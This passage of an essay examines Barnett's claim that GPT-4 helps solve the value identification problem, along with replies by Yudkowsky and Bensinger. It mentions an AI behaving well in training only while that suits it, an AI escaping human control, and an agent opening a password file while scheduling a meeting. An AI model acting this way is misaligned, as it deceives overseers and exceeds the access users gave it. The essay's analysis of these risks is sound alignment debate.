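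After GPT-4 came out, some people said that the story had been wrong, because here was a machine with common sense. Barnett makes a more careful argument. He accepts that MIRI's researchers never expected a very capable AI to be ignorant of human values. But they also wrote about a separate difficulty, the *value identification problem*, which is how to give a machine an explicit way of telling good outcomes from bad ones. A solution would be a function

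*V*(outcome) = how good people would judge that outcome to be

which programmers could build into a machine that looks for outcomes with a high *V*. A mind that merely understands human values isn't such a function, since it might lie about them or refuse to answer. GPT-4, however, does answer. Asked whether an outcome is good or bad, it gave replies that Barnett considered nearly as reasonable as an average person's. So he argued that it was well on the way to supplying *V*, and that people who had expected this step to be hard should now think alignment somewhat easier. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about *V*, or that the whole problem was solved.

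To show that MIRI had expected difficulty, Barnett quotes its researcher Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares called the flooding broom a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett finds the same expectation in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which describes a person's judgements as a finite but very long message. He takes the problem to be getting that message into the wish. He suspects that MIRI expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became dangerously powerful, when it would be too late to use that understanding. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

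Yudkowsky rejects this reading. In his 2024 note on the essay, he says that the complexity of human values matters because of what one would have to get a superintelligence to want. Replying to Barnett, he compared a model's knowledge of human values to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need good bearings, but improving them is no reason to expect it to work. On this view, predicting what people want was always going to be easier than getting a superintelligence to want it too. Complexity makes the second task harder, because a long and detailed description of human values has to end up in the superintelligence's preferences with nothing important missing.

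Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had made a related argument in a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Suppose programmers give an early AI a goal that roughly matches human values, and the AI then improves itself until it understands those values better than they do. It can now see that its goal is not what the programmers meant, but it will correct the goal only if its current goal gives it a reason to. The programmers can't get help from the finished superintelligence either, because they need the right goal before they build it. Barnett points out that Bensinger's genie is, in a sense, too obedient. It pursues exactly the goal it received, so the programmers made the mistake when they wrote the goal. He is right, but this doesn't answer Bensinger's point that understanding the mistake later won't fix it.

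Language models have changed the order of events in Bensinger's story, because they understood a great deal about people before they could do much on their own. Developers can therefore use that understanding while still deciding what a system should aim for. "Do what this model says people would want" is a very short instruction that stands for a very long one. One critic replied that a program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the situation, while a model inside the system could follow every step.

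The two sides also disagree about what training can do. MIRI's side can point out that training corrects false beliefs because they tend to cause many kinds of error, whereas an AI with the wrong aims can earn the same reward as one with the right aims by behaving well for as long as that suits it. The usual reply is that developers choose what to reward, and can penalise unwanted behaviour as easily as wrong answers. That reply is convincing for situations like those in training, but less so for a system far more capable than its trainers, in situations they never thought of.

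*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether a machine needs to understand everything people want. It argues that safety depends mainly on an AI being motivated to reject certain actions, such as escaping human control, whenever it has the opportunity to take them. An AI could have that motive without sharing people's long-term aims or thinking about morality as people do. Similarly, many employees would never steal from their employer but have no strong feelings about its strategy.

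### What current models can settle

Barnett was right that a usable approximation of *V* has turned out to be easier to get than some of MIRI's writing suggested. Anyone can ask a present-day model to judge outcomes, and in ordinary cases its judgements are sensible. But these models are much weaker evidence about the motives of a superintelligence. Both Yudkowsky's side and Barnett's expect systems that can't yet overpower anyone to behave well in most situations, so good behaviour today isn't evidence for either side.

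Even a perfect *V* would leave much of the interface problem unsolved. It describes what people in general consider good, which is enough to rule out the explosion and probably the story about the broken leg. But an assistant couldn't use it to work out which of two gyms the user wants to leave, or whether someone who asks to remove duplicates wants to keep one copy of each. Those answers depend on the individual user's plans, which the user sometimes hasn't made yet.

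Researchers can at least test whether an everyday agent acts against what it knows. They could take a case in which an agent opened a file of passwords while arranging a meeting, describe the situation to the same model, and ask whether the agent should open the file. If the model said yes, it would lack the knowledge. If it said no, it might be like Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want but doesn't care, but a more ordinary explanation is that nothing prompted it to consider the question while it was arranging the meeting. Most of the people in Huang and Cakmak's study who left out the rule for turning the heating off knew that it wouldn't turn off by itself. They presumably cared about the heating bill, but nothing had made them think about it while they were writing.
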